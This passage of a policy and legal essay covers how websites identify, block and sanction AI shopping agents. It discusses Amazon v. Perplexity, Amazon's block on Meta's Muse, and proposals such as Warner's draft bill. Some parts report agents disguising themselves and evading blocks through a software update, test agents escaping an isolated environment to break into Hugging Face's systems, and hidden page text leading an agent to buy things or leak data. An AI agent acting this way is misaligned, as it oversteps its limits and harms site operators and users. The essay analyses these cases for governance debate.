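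This only partly answers the objection. A shop could no longer single out the Consumer Reports bot, because the bot would look like any other client of the same anchor. But the shop might still be able to show all bots different prices than it shows people, which is what the bot was meant to detect.

Anonymity also rules out most sanctions. Rescorla and Barnes say that their system supports neither lists of banned agents nor audits of a particular bot's behaviour. A site can cut off an agent that has used up its requests. But if one of the anchor's clients breaks the two-console rule, the shop cannot recognise it by its credential next time, and must either tolerate it or refuse all of the anchor's clients. The system therefore restrains bots that make too many requests but hardly deters other violations. Rescorla and Barnes note that even the request limit fails if registration is cheap,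 because a bot can then collect several credentials. An anchor could make extra credentials expensive by charging for registration (they mention $100 as an example), but a violator would not forfeit the fee when it broke a rule.

An operator can exclude repeat offenders without knowing who they are. With Friedman and Resnick's once-only identifier, a site can recognise a returning visitor but cannot learn who it is. A shop could use this to ban a reseller permanently. But any system that lets an operator recognise repeat offenders also lets it exclude visitors for bad reasons. The shop could also ban a price-comparison bot, a kind of ban that Rescorla and Barnes want to prevent.

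### The power of those who keep the lists

Identification may also favour large companies. Gillmor feared that its overall effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Nottingham said at the same meeting that reputations build up over time, which could concentrate the market for bots among a few companies. New agents would have to earn the trust that established ones already have, and a shop that imposes dues on unfamiliar addresses makes it even harder for them to get started.

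Supporters reply, with good reason, that the current system is worse for small developers, who cannot afford their own network addresses. With Web Bot Auth, a small developer needs only a domain and a key. Nottingham also notes that some bots are themselves powerful, so limiting bots does not always favour the stronger side. But this reply addresses the cost of a signature, not the decision about which signatures to accept.

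Much of that decision may fall to companies such as Cloudflare. Its employees helped write the signature protocol and the registry proposal, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) offers site owners tools to decide which visitors get in and to charge them for access. Anonymous credentials would not remove this power either. Rescorla and Barnes would like bots to need only a few credentials. That is easiest with few anchors, but each anchor could then shut an applicant out of much of the Web. They suggest that a large content delivery network could be its own anchor.

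The registry proposal allows competition, since anyone can publish a list and each site can choose which lists to trust. How much this limits the power of whoever keeps a list depends on whether site owners choose for themselves or keep their network's default settings, as many seem to do with AI crawlers.

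## What courts have allowed site operators to do

A signature protocol does not help a shop when an agent's developer chooses not to sign. Amazon had this problem in 2025 with Comet, a Perplexity browser whose built-in assistant can shop for the user. After failing to keep the assistant out, Amazon asked a federal court in California to order Perplexity to stop. *Amazon v. Perplexity* became the first case in which a US federal appeals court decided how anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

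### A block that lasted until the next update

About a year before it sued, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop sending agents to its store. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon objected again. It also wanted Comet to identify the assistant in its user-agent string, the line of a Web request that names the program sending it, but Perplexity declined. Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

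Perplexity had little reason to accept the label, because identifying its assistant honestly would have led to the assistant's exclusion. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had said that the label would let it block the assistant.

Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, a set of technical traits by which a site can recognise a program. Perplexity released a software update that evaded the block, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Re-entry took very little effort, because Comet's users kept their Amazon accounts, Comet kept its name, and only the traits Amazon had used to recognise it changed.

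Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Perplexity called "bullying", and sued on November 4, 2025. It asked for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An injunction would have solved the problem of the update because it binds the company rather than one version of its software, and a company that disobeys can face penalties for contempt of court.

The court took much longer to act than Perplexity had taken to write its update. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. It was due to take effect on March 17, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). On August 4, nine months after Amazon sued, the Ninth Circuit vacated the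 injunction, which had never taken effect.

### How the assistant reaches Amazon

The appeal depended on what each computer in the system sends and which computer receives it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets out the court's description of the system, which works roughly as follows when a customer wants a games console.

1. The customer asks the assistant in Comet to find the console on Amazon.
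2. Comet, which runs on the customer's own computer, requests a page from Amazon's servers, as any browser would.
3. When the page appears, the assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshot and send back an instruction, such as which link to open.
5. The assistant carries out the instruction on the page, and Comet sends Amazon whatever request results.

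The last three steps repeat until the task is done. Perplexity's servers direct the assistant's actions but never exchange messages with Amazon's servers. Amazon receives requests from the customer's computer, through the customer's account, which helps explain why it had trouble recognising the assistant without a label.

### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA, passed in 1986, allows both criminal penalties and civil suits. To win under it, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. "Protected" covers practically any computer connected to the Internet.

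Judge Chesney, who called the question close, focused on authorisation. Amazon's customers had let the assistant into their accounts without Amazon's permission. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she thought the customers' permission did not replace Amazon's. If that reasoning had survived, an operator could have made an agent's access unlawful by refusing its developer permission, even if the operator's own customers wanted the agent to have access.

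The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity was authorised to access Amazon's computers, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed them at all. It held that accessing a computer means entering it. Perplexity's own machines did not enter Amazon's, so the remaining question was whether Perplexity entered through the assistant. Amazon argued that it did, since Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for moving through password-protected pages. Perplexity compared the assistant to ordinary browser features that act for a user, such as one that fills in an address (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026).

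The court sided with Perplexity. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer uses this tool to access Amazon. Perplexity did not access Amazon merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The first half of this argument is much easier to accept than the second. If the assistant is a tool, it cannot be liable, but it could still be Perplexity's tool rather than the customer's. The customer chooses the shop and the task, while Perplexity decides which clicks to make. The court gave more weight to the customer's choices and to the path the messages took, but it acknowledged that it might decide differently if a developer had more control.

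The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. The same words of the CFAA govern civil suits and prosecutions, so if each use of the assistant counted as Perplexity breaking into Amazon, its users might be criminally liable for helping. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision partly for this reason.

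Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. A preliminary injunction requires a risk of harm that money could not later repair. Amazon argued that the assistant might not find customers the best product or price, which would spoil their experience of the shop. The court thought customers who had chosen to use an assistant would blame the assistant. It also found limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk, and concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". An operator that wants a preliminary injunction therefore needs records of actual damage, such as fraudulent orders or overloaded servers, as well as proof that somebody ignored its rules.

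The judges kept the decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two anti-hacking laws on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, or whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

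Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review, which governs how far appeal judges should defer to the judge who granted an injunction, and that their ruling would "occupy the field" in an area with few precedents, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

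Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the Ninth Circuit something that "its own servers contradicted", and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation is unproven, but the August decision depends on a factual description of which servers communicate with which, so evidence that the description was wrong would matter a great deal.

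### The earlier cases

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was the most useful precedent for Amazon. Power Ventures ran a service that caused messages to be sent on Facebook with its users' consent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held it liable under the CFAA. Judge Chesney's distinction between a user's consent and a platform's permission comes from this reasoning. The 2026 panel replied that the earlier court had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Power Ventures' systems had also acted on Facebook directly rather than through a user's machine.

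In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found that a browser extension was not accessing Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant also clicks and buys, so it falls somewhere between the two cases. The panel treated the lack of direct contact between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's as decisive.

Both sides also had to address *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database that his job allowed him to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the CFAA covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits but not using permitted parts for a bad purpose. The Ninth Circuit took its definition of access as entry from this case. *Van Buren* also makes the CFAA poorly suited to enforcing most of a site's norms, because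 they govern how visitors behave on pages they are already allowed to enter.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit held that scraping publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Perplexity likewise argued that the CFAA does not bar companies from publicly available websites, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That argument is stronger for Amazon's product pages than for its checkout, which is behind a password. If a court finds that a developer does access Amazon, whether a page is behind a password will matter again.

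### Agents that run in the developer's cloud

Muse, the Meta assistant that Amazon blocked in September 2026, is built differently from Comet. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta has said Muse runs in a secure virtual machine, a simulated computer, on Meta's cloud platform. If Muse's requests go straight from that machine to Amazon, then Meta's computer is communicating with Amazon's servers, whereas the Ninth Circuit did not find that Perplexity's computers did so.

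Amazon would therefore have a better CFAA claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity, though not a certain one. Meta could still argue that the customer does the accessing, because the customer sets the task, supplies the login and only rents the computer from Meta. There is some precedent for this argument. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, in which a company recorded television programmes on its own equipment at its customers' request. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, however. Even if a court found that Meta did access Amazon, it would still have to decide whether the access was authorised, a question the Ninth Circuit did not address.

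More autonomy could also change the result. The panel noted that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted by the AI litigation site ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). An agent with a standing instruction to keep a household supplied might choose where and when to buy for months without asking anyone. If the customer does not know that the agent has gone to Amazon, it is harder to say that the customer accessed the site. A court might then look to the developer, who designed the agent to make such choices. It might also find that neither of them *intentionally* accessed Amazon, in which case the CFAA would apply to neither. The law firm Shumaker points out that many laws depend on what a person knows, intends or causes, and that the Ninth Circuit gave no general rule for attributing an agent's acts.

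The Ninth Circuit's reading is reasonable, since the route an agent's connection takes matters under a law against breaking into computers. It makes little difference to a shop, though, because the agent looks at the same pages and places the same order wherever the browser runs. Developers can also choose the route, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. A developer that takes this advice reduces its exposure under the CFAA without changing what its agent does in the shop.

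The same choice probably makes the agent harder to block, so the ruling gives operators the least help with the agents that are hardest for them to stop on their own. A site can learn to recognise the IP addresses of a large company's cloud, but an agent on a customer's laptop uses the IP address, browser and login of a customer the shop wants to serve.

### The block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, on the evening of September 20 without waiting for a court ruling, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin gives the fullest account of the two companies' positions.

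Amazon argues that an application that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions about whether to take part. It compares Muse to food delivery apps, which have the same obligation to restaurants. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, that Meta never said Muse would visit the store, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. It also alleges that Muse scrapes account data and shows people products without regard to their shopping history.

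When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because a secure store holds them and the agent can use them without seeing them. This is compatible with Amazon's objection that the login details are in Meta's hands. Meta did not respond when three news organisations asked about the block, so its position on whether Amazon may refuse Muse has to be inferred from its refusal to remove the store.

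Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep Muse out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the sponsored listings. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. In 2025 Amazon began testing its own agent, "Buy For Me", which buys from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Amazon's complaints about Muse may still be true, but these motives suggest that better identification alone would not necessarily get Muse readmitted.

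The Ninth Circuit refused to order Perplexity to stay away from Amazon, but none of the rulings in the case prevents Amazon from blocking agents. An operator that loses in court can still use whatever control it has through its own servers.

### Whom each measure punishes

Besides blocking, Amazon can use its contracts, its control over accounts and other branches of law. These measures differ in whom they harm and in what Amazon must show first.

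| Measure | Who bears the loss | What Amazon needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the agent's requests | The agent's users, and the developer if they give up on the agent | A way to recognise the agent |
| Closing an account | The customer | Evidence that an agent used the account |
| Suing a customer for breach of contract | The customer | Proof that the customer accepted the terms and broke them |
| Suing a developer for breach of contract | The developer | Proof that the developer itself is bound by the terms |
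| Suing a developer in tort | The developer | Proof of a civil wrong, such as causing customers to break their contracts |
| Suing a developer under the CFAA | The developer | Proof that the developer entered Amazon's computers |

The agent itself bears none of these losses, because it owns nothing that Amazon could take and the law treats it as a tool.

Contract is the route that the Ninth Circuit most clearly left open. The court said in a footnote that its decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". The words "for its users" matter because customers accept the Conditions of Use, but a developer may never have done so. Amazon cannot bind a developer just by writing terms that mention whoever enables an agent. It would have to show that Perplexity or Meta accepted the terms in some way, perhaps by opening accounts to test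 its product.

LinkedIn used a contract claim to exclude hiQ after losing its appeal over the CFAA, the federal hacking law. The district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended in a consent judgment, which both sides accept, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Damages of that size would be trivial for a company as large as Meta, but a permanent injunction would still restrict it.

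Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, might reach a developer that never accepted any terms. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property (here, Amazon's servers), and tortious interference, which can mean knowingly causing another person to break a contract. Tortious interference fits the August decision rather well. If the customer is the one who visits Amazon, the customer also breaks the Conditions of Use by bringing an agent, and Amazon could argue that Perplexity built and promoted the means of doing so after Amazon had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide any such claim.

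Goldman mentions an older case with similar facts, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he understands it, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce concert tickets and routed their requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Although the brokers operated the software, Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster would now have to pursue the brokers instead, or whether the case suggests that Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds. He warns that the facts remain unclear. Still, RMG's help in evading blocks resembles the update that Perplexity allegedly released, and a court might well treat evasion as the developer's own act even if it attributes the shopping to the customer.

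The Ninth Circuit identified the customer as the one who accesses Amazon, which also raised the question of what Amazon can do to customers. A CFAA claim against a customer looks weak while their account is open. Under *Van Buren*, a customer who enters an area that Amazon has opened to them does not violate the CFAA just by breaking a rule about which software to use there. The claim would be stronger if Amazon had closed the account and the customer got back in by some trick. Amazon could in principle sue customers for breach of contract, but a single order placed by an assistant causes little provable loss, and few shops want to be known for suing their customers.

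Closing the account is cheaper than a lawsuit and requires no judge. Amazon can do it without knowing which company made the agent, although it still has to detect that an agent used the account. A customer would lose saved addresses and payment details, order records and the means of returning purchases, so the threat should influence an ordinary shopper more than a reseller with a dozen spare accounts. Amazon can also use this penalty against agents that run on the customer's own machine, including ones that the customer wrote, for which there is no company to sue.

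The measure is also harsh on people who did not realise they were breaking a rule. Someone who installs a popular browser and asks it to buy batteries has probably not read Amazon's terms for agents. Amazon's popup gave Muse's users that information before their accounts were at risk, and a customer who carries on after seeing it has a much weaker excuse. Amazon also has a reason of its own to close few accounts, because each one belongs to someone who was trying to buy something.

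## Who should be allowed to punish agents, and under what limits

Anyone with enough control to punish agents can also exclude them arbitrarily. Amazon can use the controls that shut out an agent placing fraudulent orders to shut out one that merely skips its advertisements. The owner of a proxy that can cancel Girona's acceptance of the worse kidney could use it to cancel any other message they disliked. Lawyers, philosophers and legislators disagree about how to limit this power.

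### The case for users

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for limiting operators in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They defend three principles.

- *Delegation.* People who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised.
- *Transparency.* Operators should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent need only show that somebody has authorised it.
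- *Proportional restriction.* An operator should restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk of harm. The restriction must help to prevent that harm, no milder measure may be enough, and the costs must not outweigh the benefits.

Good reasons for a restriction include server load, fraud, other people's privacy, and conduct that would be illegal if the user did it in person. A support group may also keep agents out so that its members talk only to people. Locking customers in and protecting a competitive position are bad reasons. Pattison and colleagues think that protecting advertising revenue may also be a bad reason, since the law already lets people block advertisements.

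Under these principles, Amazon could refuse Muse until it identified itself. To keep blocking it after that, Amazon would have to point to a concrete risk, perhaps in how Meta stores login details, and explain why a milder measure, such as asking customers to confirm each order, would not be enough. Perplexity would also have had less reason to leave Comet's assistant unlabelled, because labelling it would not have led automatically to a block.

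### Whether a customer's right extends to an agent

The argument for delegation depends on customers being entitled to use the shop. But much of that entitlement comes from the shop's own terms, and Amazon could reply that it only ever invited people to shop in person or with agents it accepts. Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to a browser, which the customer chooses, and note that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers. But the right to run such software does not oblige a site to serve people who use it, and many news sites refuse to display an article until the reader turns the ad blocker off.

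A right to delegate would therefore be largely new, and Pattison and colleagues ask for new legislation. The case for it has to rest on its benefits. Agents could save people time, make it easier to switch between services, and give ordinary users the kind of help the wealthy get from brokers and personal assistants. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that independent agents could counterbalance the platforms. Boulos, who works at the AI company Imbue, had already argued in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (2025) that arbitrary blocking threatens liberty as well as consumer choice.

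The argument also assumes that an agent uses only its user's access. A site may forbid a subscriber to share a login with a friend, so it could arguably forbid sharing one with an agent. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something the friend would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an agent is not a potential customer. That is true of the software, but its developer may benefit by charging for the service or learning from the pages the agent reads. Pattison and colleagues reply that an agent that collects training data on the side has exceeded what its user authorised, but the site cannot see what the developer does with a page after the agent has read it.

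Finally, the argument assumes that a private company with power over what other people may lawfully do must justify its restrictions. That assumption is persuasive for Amazon, which many sellers and customers can't easily avoid, but much less so for a hobbyist's forum. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which he released as a discussion draft in June, fits the assumption better because it would create a right to delegate only on platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year.

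AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* describes a narrower right, proposed by Fradkin and Imas. It would cover an agent that works through the user's own browser and login, acts only at the user's direction, identifies itself, and collects no more data than the transaction requires. Comet's assistant would not be covered because it did not identify itself. Muse would not be covered even if it identified itself, because it runs on Meta's computers. Excluding Muse for that reason is hard to defend, since the customer's interest in delegating is the same wherever the browser runs.

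### A presumption of authorisation

Wu's commentary *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, published by Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, makes a more limited proposal that concerns only the federal hacking law, the CFAA. Wu argues that courts should presume that a developer shares the user's authorisation when its agent carries out the user's task. The site could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular visit served the developer's own ends. Unlike the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, this test does not depend on which computer contacts the site, so it would protect Muse as well as Comet.

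Wu gives three grounds for the presumption.

1. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a person's authority extends to whoever carries out the task for them. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company had used automated tools to download Oracle's files for Oracle's own customers. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer-access law, even though Oracle's terms prohibited the method, because the customers were entitled to the files.
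2. *Van Buren* asks whether a gate is open or closed to a person. The customer's login still works, so Amazon's objection concerns only which software she brings through the gate.
3. The CFAA is a criminal law and has to give fair warning. Without the presumption, whether a purchase is a crime could depend on where the software runs and whether the shop has objected to it, which the customer may not know.

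Wu's argument is weakest on technical blocks. He calls Amazon's block on Comet "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code" and concludes that evading it doesn't rebut the presumption. But he acknowledges that the Supreme Court left open whether such limits count as gates. If they do, an agent that disguises itself to get past one has bypassed a closed gate.

The exception for developers who serve their own ends would also be hard to use. Wu notes that the site can examine the agent's requests on its own servers and uncover the rest through a lawsuit. But an agent that fills a basket and also copies the page for its developer may send the same requests as one that only fills the basket, so the site would have to sue before it had much evidence.

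Neither problem seems fatal, because the presumption takes away only one of an operator's ways to enforce its rules. Amazon could still block agents, close accounts and sue for breach of contract. Wu observes that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon closed the account of anyone who used Comet's assistant, although its terms allow it. One can accept his presumption and still deny that Amazon has a duty to admit agents. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) gives another reason to keep the hacking law narrow. In a joint brief with the ACLU, the institute warned that Amazon's reading would deter journalists and researchers who collect information from websites.

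### The case for operators

Operators reply that they often bear the loss when an agent goes wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its analysis of Warner's bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes an investigation that found about 700 agents took part. The firm asks how much more access a duty to admit agents would give attackers.

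The incident is weak evidence about shopping assistants, because its agents exploited security flaws rather than using access that customers had given them. But it shows how much harm a large number of agents can do before anyone understands what is happening. A shopping agent can also cause harm by mistake. Hidden text on a seller's page might cause it to buy something or reveal personal data, or it might book a far more expensive hotel than its user wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not say whether the customer, the seller, the platform or the developer should pay for such mistakes.

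Admitting agents also costs money. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering a single question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. In its complaint, quoted by RetailWire, Amazon says it has to detect agents' visits and exclude them before billing advertisers, who pay only for visits by people. Press Gazette reported that Digital Content Next, whose members include the Associated Press and The New York Times, told the Ninth Circuit that publishers cannot protect the income that supports journalism unless they can keep agents out.

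Pattison and colleagues would let operators restrict access or charge for it to cover such costs. Operators want a stronger right to refuse access without giving a reason, and they base it on contract and property. In its April 2026 brief, the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, argued that customers cannot pass on their access to password-protected pages to a third party that the owner has told to stay out. US competition law offers some support, because the Supreme Court held in *Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals.

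Atkinson (2025) gives the most developed academic version of the property argument in *In the Mood to Exclude*, where he urges courts to revive the claim of trespass to chattels. Courts have usually asked whether a bot burdened the site's servers. In 2000 a court barred a crawler that made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, but in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) Intel lost because a former employee's mass emails had not damaged or impaired its computers. Atkinson argues that a website is property in its own right, separate from its text, and that a bot can harm it by reducing its value. A scraper that gets past a site's barriers and gives readers the content elsewhere takes visitors and advertising away from the site even if its servers run normally. On this view, the owner should keep the right to exclude bots even if someone gets around the barrier.

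This argument is strong for the case Atkinson has in mind, an AI company that copies articles and answers readers' questions in the publisher's place. It is weaker for an agent that comes to buy something. Lost value is also a broad kind of harm. An assistant that finds the same batteries cheaper elsewhere reduces the value of Amazon's site, but so does any competitor with lower prices. *The Platform Property Paradox* (2026) adds that a network's value grows as more people take part, and that the law lets platforms capture this value by giving them property-like rights. If customers and sellers create much of the value, ownership is a better reason for letting Amazon protect its servers than for letting it choose its customers' assistants.

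The operators' best argument is that they may need a rule before they can prove harm. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent confirmed that it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent does little damage, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers, and Wikipedia would need a rule before they arrived. Pattison and colleagues allow for this by accepting two kinds of evidence, records of past harm and safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. But a small site can't test every agent that might visit, and even Amazon could not test Muse thoroughly without Meta's help.

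It would be fairer to ask developers for this evidence, because they can test their agents before release. Warner's discussion draft moves toward this by letting independent bodies certify agents. The law would presume that a certified agent met its duties unless someone showed otherwise. No certifier would be allowed to get most of its revenue from a single platform or developer.

### Who should hold the power

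A site's owner is one of several parties that could punish an agent. These parties differ in what they can observe, what they can take away from the agent, and who can correct their mistakes.

| Who punishes | What it can see | What it can withhold | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Requests and orders on its own pages | Pages, orders and accounts | Customers who can go elsewhere; courts |
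| Network intermediary | Traffic to many sites | Access to many sites at once | Site owners who review their settings |
| Registry | Registration details and complaints | A listing that sites require | Sites that can use another list; courts |
| Federation of institutions | Records that its members share | Access to every member | The other members |
| Developer | The agent's instructions and logs | The agent, or a user's account with it | Users, regulators and courts |
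| State | Whatever it can compel others to disclose | Money, registration or permission to operate | Courts and voters |

Developers have the best evidence of what their agents were asked to do. If one of Basket's customers ends up with twenty consoles, only Basket's developer can tell whether the customer asked for twenty or the agent misread the request. The developer can also suspend a reseller everywhere at once. But it loses a paying customer by doing so, and in the simulated town an organisation that both ran agents and judged complaints could let its own agents off. A developer is therefore well placed to act first on a complaint, as long as the shop can still act if the developer does nothing.

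A network such as Cloudflare can notice a scraper that takes only a few pages from each of a thousand sites, but the network's mistakes also affect all of those sites. Two networks already account for 75% of the refusals that Chen and colleagues measured, and site owners who never open their settings do little to limit these networks' power. A federation that required several members to agree before a ban spread would better protect agents from one member's grudge, but it would respond more slowly to a real attack.

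*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives a central role to an independent registry that ties every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Withdrawing an agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". If nobody could register twice under different names, this would make re-entry much harder, but it would also leave a wrongly excluded company with nowhere else to go. The paper lists how the registry should be governed as an open question, though this would have to be settled before sites started to require registration.

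Government is slower but has more formal checks on it. Under Warner's draft, developers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could deregister a developer whose agents broke their duties to users. A large platform could refuse an agent that was unregistered, that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards, but would have to file them with the FTC for publication. Warner introduced the bill on July 21, and it was before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it. According to the firm, the bill envisions a separate access point for agents and does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet's assistant does.

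Competition is another reason not to leave all enforcement to the largest sites. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, accepts that platforms have legitimate interests in security and fraud prevention but considers the danger to competition obvious, since agents do not look at advertisements. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026) warns that dominant retailers could also control the leading agents and use them to favour themselves. Amazon, for example, blocks Muse, which competes with its own shopping agent.

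Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, think that preventing concentrations of power probably matters less among software agents than in human society. That may be right where one designer controls the whole system, but on the Web, companies hold the power over agents, and the people who lose access are those companies' customers and competitors.

A reasonable rule would set stricter limits on a punisher the more its target would lose from a mistaken punishment. A small shop could refuse agents more or less as it liked. A dominant shop, a network or a registry would need evidence that others can check, and someone else would hear the appeal. That reviewer needs oversight too. The dissertation *Governing Governance* describes levels of institutions, where higher ones regulate the rules that lower ones may make. In Warner's scheme, the FTC would oversee the platforms,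 and courts would oversee the FTC.

### What a punished agent is owed

Cranefield and Oren describe accountability as a process with three phases. One party gives an account of what it did, the other questions it, and a judgment, which may include a sanction, comes only after that. Suppose a shop finds that Basket has ordered six consoles for one address, against a limit of two per customer. The shop asks Basket's developer for an explanation and learns that three colleagues each ordered two for delivery to their office. If the shop had blocked Basket automatically, it would have punished agents that followed the rule.

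If Basket did break the rule, the shop has remedies besides a sanction. It can cancel the extra orders, ask for compensation, or require a change that prevents a repeat. These may achieve more than a ban if the mistake was honest.

Warner's discussion draft contains a fairly complete procedure for a platform that refuses an agent on security or privacy grounds.

1. The platform tells the developer why the agent failed to meet its standards.
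2. It reports the basis for the refusal to the FTC, which publishes the report without personal or commercially sensitive details.
3. The developer gets time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The platform may keep the agent out until the developer shows that it meets the standards.
4. The developer may appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it.

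The platform can contain the agent immediately and defend its decision afterwards, which addresses much of the operators' worry about having to prove harm first. But this order harms developers whose agents are blocked by mistake, and a small company might lose most of its customers in two weeks.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a company that hosts users' content to give reasons when it removes a post or closes an account because the content was illegal or broke its terms. The company must state the facts it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how the user can challenge it. If a forum closed an account because an agent had used it to post insults, the forum would normally have to give the account holder these reasons. It would not have to do so for spam, because the article exempts deceptive commercial content posted in high volume. The article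 probably does not cover a shop that refuses an agent's request for a page, because the shop is not acting on content that the user has posted.

Explaining how an agent was caught helps violators improve their disguise. Amazon could tell Meta that Muse had failed to identify itself but withhold the traits that gave it away. An independent reviewer could examine the technical evidence in private. Cloudflare's case against Perplexity shows why such a review would be useful. Outsiders could follow Cloudflare's test with unlisted domains, but they could not check its count of millions of disguised requests.

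Sanctions should also usually expire. A permanent ban deters more than a temporary one only if the violator can't cheaply return. The reseller from the formal models can buy a new identity for 3, and would do so whether a ban cost it 60 or only 6, so a shorter ban would deter it just as much. The permanent ban does its full damage only to someone who obeys it, such as an honest customer excluded by mistake. Where re-entry is difficult, the operator has to weigh the added deterrence of a longer ban against the harm to anyone banned by mistake.

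None of these protections helps an agent that nobody can identify, because the operator has no one to notify and can't tell whose appeal it is hearing. Many sites now give honest developers a reason not to sign their requests. Limiting warnings, explanations and a date when they can return to identified agents may be useful, because it would give those developers a reason to sign.

### Rules an unfamiliar agent can read

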